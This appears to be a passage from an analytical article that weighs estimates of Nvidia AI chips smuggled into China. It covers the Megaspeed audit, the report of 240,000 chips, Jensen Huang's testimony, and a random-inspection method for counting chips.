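| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 1.23 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 | 1.54 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 | 1.54 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 | 1.47 |

Different assumptions about the mix of chips also widen the gap in H100e for 2025. ChinaTalk's figures for that year average 1.44 H100e per chip and Epoch AI's average 1.71. If a B200 is worth 2.5 H100e and every other chip one, Blackwells made up about 30 percent of the chips in ChinaTalk's estimate and nearly half in Epoch AI's. The Financial Times' reporting and the Supermicro indictment both suggest a large Blackwell share, which favours Epoch AI's mix.

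The similar chip counts are weaker confirmation than independent estimates would provide, because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 unchanged, Epoch AI used CNAS's vendor ranges, and both later models used the Financial Times report and the Supermicro case.

ChinaTalk also tried to check its figures from the demand side. Nick Corvino estimated that China would need roughly 2.8 million H100e to train and run its AI models. Zakaria's independent supply-side total was also about 2.8 million. This agreement supports the overall total but provides almost no evidence about smuggling. Zakaria's interval for all Chinese computing power runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million, so his smuggling figure could be zero or twice as large and the total would still fall within it.

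Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Zakaria's supply-side figures give a similar share, 52 percent of his total. He put remote access at about 1,026,000 H100e, more than twice his figure for smuggling, but it was the part of his estimate he was least certain about.

### The report of 240,000 chips

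A much larger alleged case emerged in November 2026. According to The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia*, Alice Huang, a businesswoman who formerly controlled Megaspeed and is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, helped arrange shipments of at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* relays the report that a network of companies around a Shanghai firm, Century Litong, moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. The implied price of $31,250 a chip is plausible for those models.

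The number comes from two people who know Alice Huang, according to Grunewald. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling and says Huang left in August 2025. The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

Chinese financial records support parts of the story but cover far fewer chips. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) reports that up to 764 servers and computing modules linked to Huang's circle appeared in a central-bank registry of equipment that companies had used to secure financing. If each held eight chips, that would be about 6,100 chips, or 2.5 percent of 240,000. The records do not establish whether the chips were banned or how they entered the country.

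One entry describes 1,024 chips with a combined "989 PFLOPs", or about 0.97 petaflops each. That is far above the speed of an H20 and close to that of an H100, but it is also the speed of the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. The loan documents in The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) are more telling, because they list a rack of 72 banned Blackwell chips and a separate Blackwell server at the same Shanghai data centre.

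Some of the 240,000 chips may be the Megaspeed chips already on Epoch AI's list, so adding them all to the list could count some chips twice. Epoch AI assumed that 80 percent of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips were B200s, while the new report describes mostly Hoppers. That suggests the two sets are largely different, although 240,000 chips that were "mostly" Hoppers could still include 40,000 B200s. The combined total would be about 397,000 chips if the sets don't overlap, and about 347,000 if the 240,000 include all the Megaspeed chips.

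Either figure is a large share of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips through 2025. That median implies about 280,000 smuggled Hoppers, so a single network would have moved most of them, unless many arrived in 2026. If the report is accurate, either the total was well above the median or journalists and prosecutors have now found far more than a quarter of the smuggled chips. Two unnamed sources are not enough to show which is true, or to rule out that the 240,000 figure is too high.

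## Nvidia's counterclaims and the evidence on them

Jensen Huang's denials mattered because Nvidia knows more than any outside researcher about where its chips first go. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) quotes him as saying in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He also argued that Nvidia's newest systems were too big to smuggle, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026). A rack of 72 Blackwell chips can weigh more than 3,300 pounds, but most of the known cases involve ordinary servers, typically with eight chips each, and freight companies carry loads heavier than either a server or a rack.

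Some evidence already existed when Huang spoke. The Information reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked Dell and Supermicro to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2025 the Singaporean minister K. Shanmugam said that servers in a fraud investigation might contain Nvidia chips. Neither report proves that a chip reached China. On the most charitable reading, Huang meant that Nvidia had not confirmed a case itself, which would be weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled unless somebody had been looking hard for them.

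Huang no longer makes the claim. House members asked him repeatedly on 1 December 2026 whether he stood by it, and he would not answer. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres and cloud companies, with "sources of leakages" along the path (transcript in Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*).

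Huang now makes a narrower claim. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the senators he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them. This claim concerns only what Nvidia believed about its customers, so it could be true however many chips were smuggled.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in a low figure, since evidence of large-scale smuggling strengthens the case for tighter controls on its exports. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang met President Trump and Republican senators in December 2025, while technology executives were lobbying for limited chip sales to China. A year later he told House members that selling Blackwells to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*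 (2026). On the other side, Grunewald and Fist argue for stronger enforcement, and a high estimate helps their case. The two House chairmen want Congress to pass export control legislation by the end of the year, and the answers they chose to highlight mostly embarrass Huang.

### Singapore's share of revenue

Grunewald and Fist pointed out that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia responds that the figure reflects where it bills customers, and that most of the goods ship elsewhere.

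This is a good answer to anyone who treats the 18 percent as a measure of chips on their way to China, because a multinational company can pay through its Singapore office for servers that it installs in another country. But it doesn't show where the goods ended up. Megaspeed, for instance, imported its chips into Malaysia and Indonesia, and the dispute is about what happened to them after that. Singapore's share of revenue shouldn't change an estimate much in either direction, and neither the CNAS model nor Epoch AI's uses it.

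### A poor investment and a drop in the bucket

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported $1 billion of black-market sales. Nvidia replied that data centres built from smuggled products were a poor investment because it services and supports only authorised products.

Lack of support makes a smuggled chip worth less to its buyer. If a chip fails and nobody can repair it, the buyer has to replace it, so the number of smuggled chips still working may be well below the number that entered China. Neither effect limits how many chips can be smuggled, though, and buyers have been willing to pay far more than US prices. Some lenders also seem to disagree with Nvidia about whether the chips are a bad investment. Raw Story, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Shanghai Shuoyao put up a single 72-chip GB300 rack as collateral for a bank loan of about $14 million. That is about $194,000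 per chip, while a B300 in an eight-chip server costs about $69,000 in the United States. Unless the bank had other security, it must have valued the rack at roughly Chinese black-market prices.

In October 2026, Nvidia called the scale of smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and a non-factor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. "A drop in the bucket" could be consistent with a high estimate if the comparison is with world supply. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of around 22 million H100e.

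The same 660,000 H100e is about a third of China's computing power, which makes "non-factor" much harder to defend. The other two thirds would be about 1.3 million H100e. If that remainder is right, smuggled chips would make up about 18 percent of China's total at the low end of Epoch AI's interval (290,000) and about 55 percent at the high end (1.6 million). ChinaTalk's figures give a lower share, 16 percent, partly because its total for China includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia's statement and Epoch AI's estimate can therefore both be roughly right for the world as a whole, but on any of these figures smuggling matters a good deal to China.

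### The Megaspeed audit

Megaspeed is a useful test of how well chips can be counted because customs records, sales records and physical inspections all exist for this one customer. Bloomberg used customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia to estimate that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, according to Thairath Online. Tom's Hardware reported that US officials noticed the imports did not match the capacity of the data centres Megaspeed had disclosed.

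Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. According to Grunewald, Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead reports that Nvidia gave officials a count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, and that this count was 50,000 short.

If Nvidia's list included all 136,000 chips, its inspectors failed to find 50,000 of them. If the list omitted those 50,000, the inspectors could have found every chip on it without knowing the others existed. That would explain why Nvidia could tell Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be.

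Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses, and it has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips. It has not said how many it found on the extra visits. If "substantially" all means 95 percent of 136,000 chips, 6,800 would still be missing. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on that, according to Stanciuc.

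Huang went further in October 2026 and said Nvidia had "counted every one", according to Slashdot's *The Most Glaring Contradiction in Jensen Huang's Testimony* (2026), which excerpts the New York Times. On 1 December he told the House interviewers that he did not recall or know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a chief executive can rely on his staff's count without remembering the total, but his testimony can't be used to confirm that count. He also has a personal stake, having admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive.

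Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang told the Senate that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let inspectors look inside some boxes. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put the company on a no-ship list and told Huang afterwards, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Huang could not confirm whether Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about its concerns at the time.

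Yet in November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and was told no. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia having already cut Megaspeed off, unless it asked before June. Malaysian trade records also show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that month. Nvidia or a server maker may have sold them before the ban, or Megaspeed may have bought them from someone else. Bloomberg's total of 136,000 runs through November, so it may include these chips. If it does, and Nvidia's count left them out, they would account for about a third of the 50,000.

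CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies smuggling, says it cooperated with US inspections, and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is leading the criminal investigation. A fast-growing cloud company could easily have thousands of chips in boxes that it hasn't installed yet, but a company sending chips to China would have a reason to keep inspectors away from its boxes. Nobody outside the investigations can yet tell which is true of Megaspeed.

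Megaspeed accounts for roughly 110,000 of the 282,000 H100e on Epoch AI's list of known cases. Epoch AI's discount reduces that to about half on average. If Nvidia did find every chip, the median of Epoch AI's calculation from known cases would fall from 530,000 H100e to around 380,000. If all 50,000 chips went to China, the median would rise by about as much. Both results assume that the detection rate stays the same.

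### Traces of banned chips in China

According to Liu, in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*, the Israeli security firm Lava used monitoring systems linked to the network of state-owned China Telecom to find the 32 B300s that prompted Nvidia's "drop in the bucket" remark. Lava could not tell where the chips were. They could be in a data centre abroad connected to the network, in which case they would not count as smuggled. The finding is good evidence that somebody on a Chinese network was using banned chips, but weaker evidence that the chips were in China.

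The Blackwell systems at the Shanghai data centre are better evidence that chips are physically in China. Bloomberg ran the serial number of Shanghai Shuoyao's rack through a public warranty database and traced it to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Alice Huang has links to the site, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware there.

Chinese tax invoices give larger quantities. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, they show that Sharetronic, a Chinese firm that sells and rents AI servers, sold 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for about $92 million. Bloomberg could not determine which chips were inside, but US controls covered all the options. At eight chips per server, the sale would include about 2,500 chips.

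C4ADS used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy roughly 450 chips at $30,000 each. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it had only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

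Together these traces amount to about 3,000 chips, less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000. They rule out the claim that no chips were diverted, but they can't establish the total, because nobody knows what fraction of smuggled chips leaves such a trace. For example, a firm that buys a rack without borrowing has no reason to file the rack's serial number with a lender.

### How to make a real count

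Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has developed and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but his written statement does not explain how it works. Any such system can count only the chips that send it data. Smugglers would presumably try to disable it or keep the machines offline, so its most useful output might be a list of chips that have stopped sending data, which inspectors could then look for.

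Random inspection would work without the smugglers' cooperation. The calculation that CNAS proposed in 2023 for a register of exported chips can be written as a general formula. If N chips are missing out of S on the register, the number of inspections needed for a probability p of finding at least one missing chip is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

With p at 90 percent, it gives these results:

| Missing chips (N) | Chips on the register (S) | Inspections needed |
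|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 136,000 | 6 |
| 466,000 | 10 million | 49 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 230 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 2,302 |

The first row corresponds to the Megaspeed dispute. Checking six chips would have been enough if the inspectors had chosen them at random from the full 136,000 and Megaspeed had let them see every one. The second row uses Epoch AI's median with an illustrative register of 10 million chips. Even a small random sample would probably reveal smuggling on that scale.

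Random inspections could also be used to estimate how many chips are missing, though this is harder than finding one missing chip. If 4.7 percent of the 10 million chips were missing, about 1,200 random inspections would measure that share to within one percentage point, or 100,000 chips, with 90 percent confidence. That range is much narrower than any current model gives. BIS had six export control officers in the region in June 2025, so each would have to do about 200 inspections.

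The inspectors would have to pick individual chips at random, because whole warehouses of chips probably go missing together, and checking many chips in one building adds little information. They would also have to switch each chip on and read its identity electronically, since the brokers in the Supermicro case allegedly moved serial-number labels onto dummy servers. A missing chip might be broken or resold elsewhere, so the result would be an upper limit on how many of the registered chips had been smuggled. The register would also have to be complete, because if Nvidia's list of Megaspeed's chips really left out 50,000, no sample drawn from that list could have included them.
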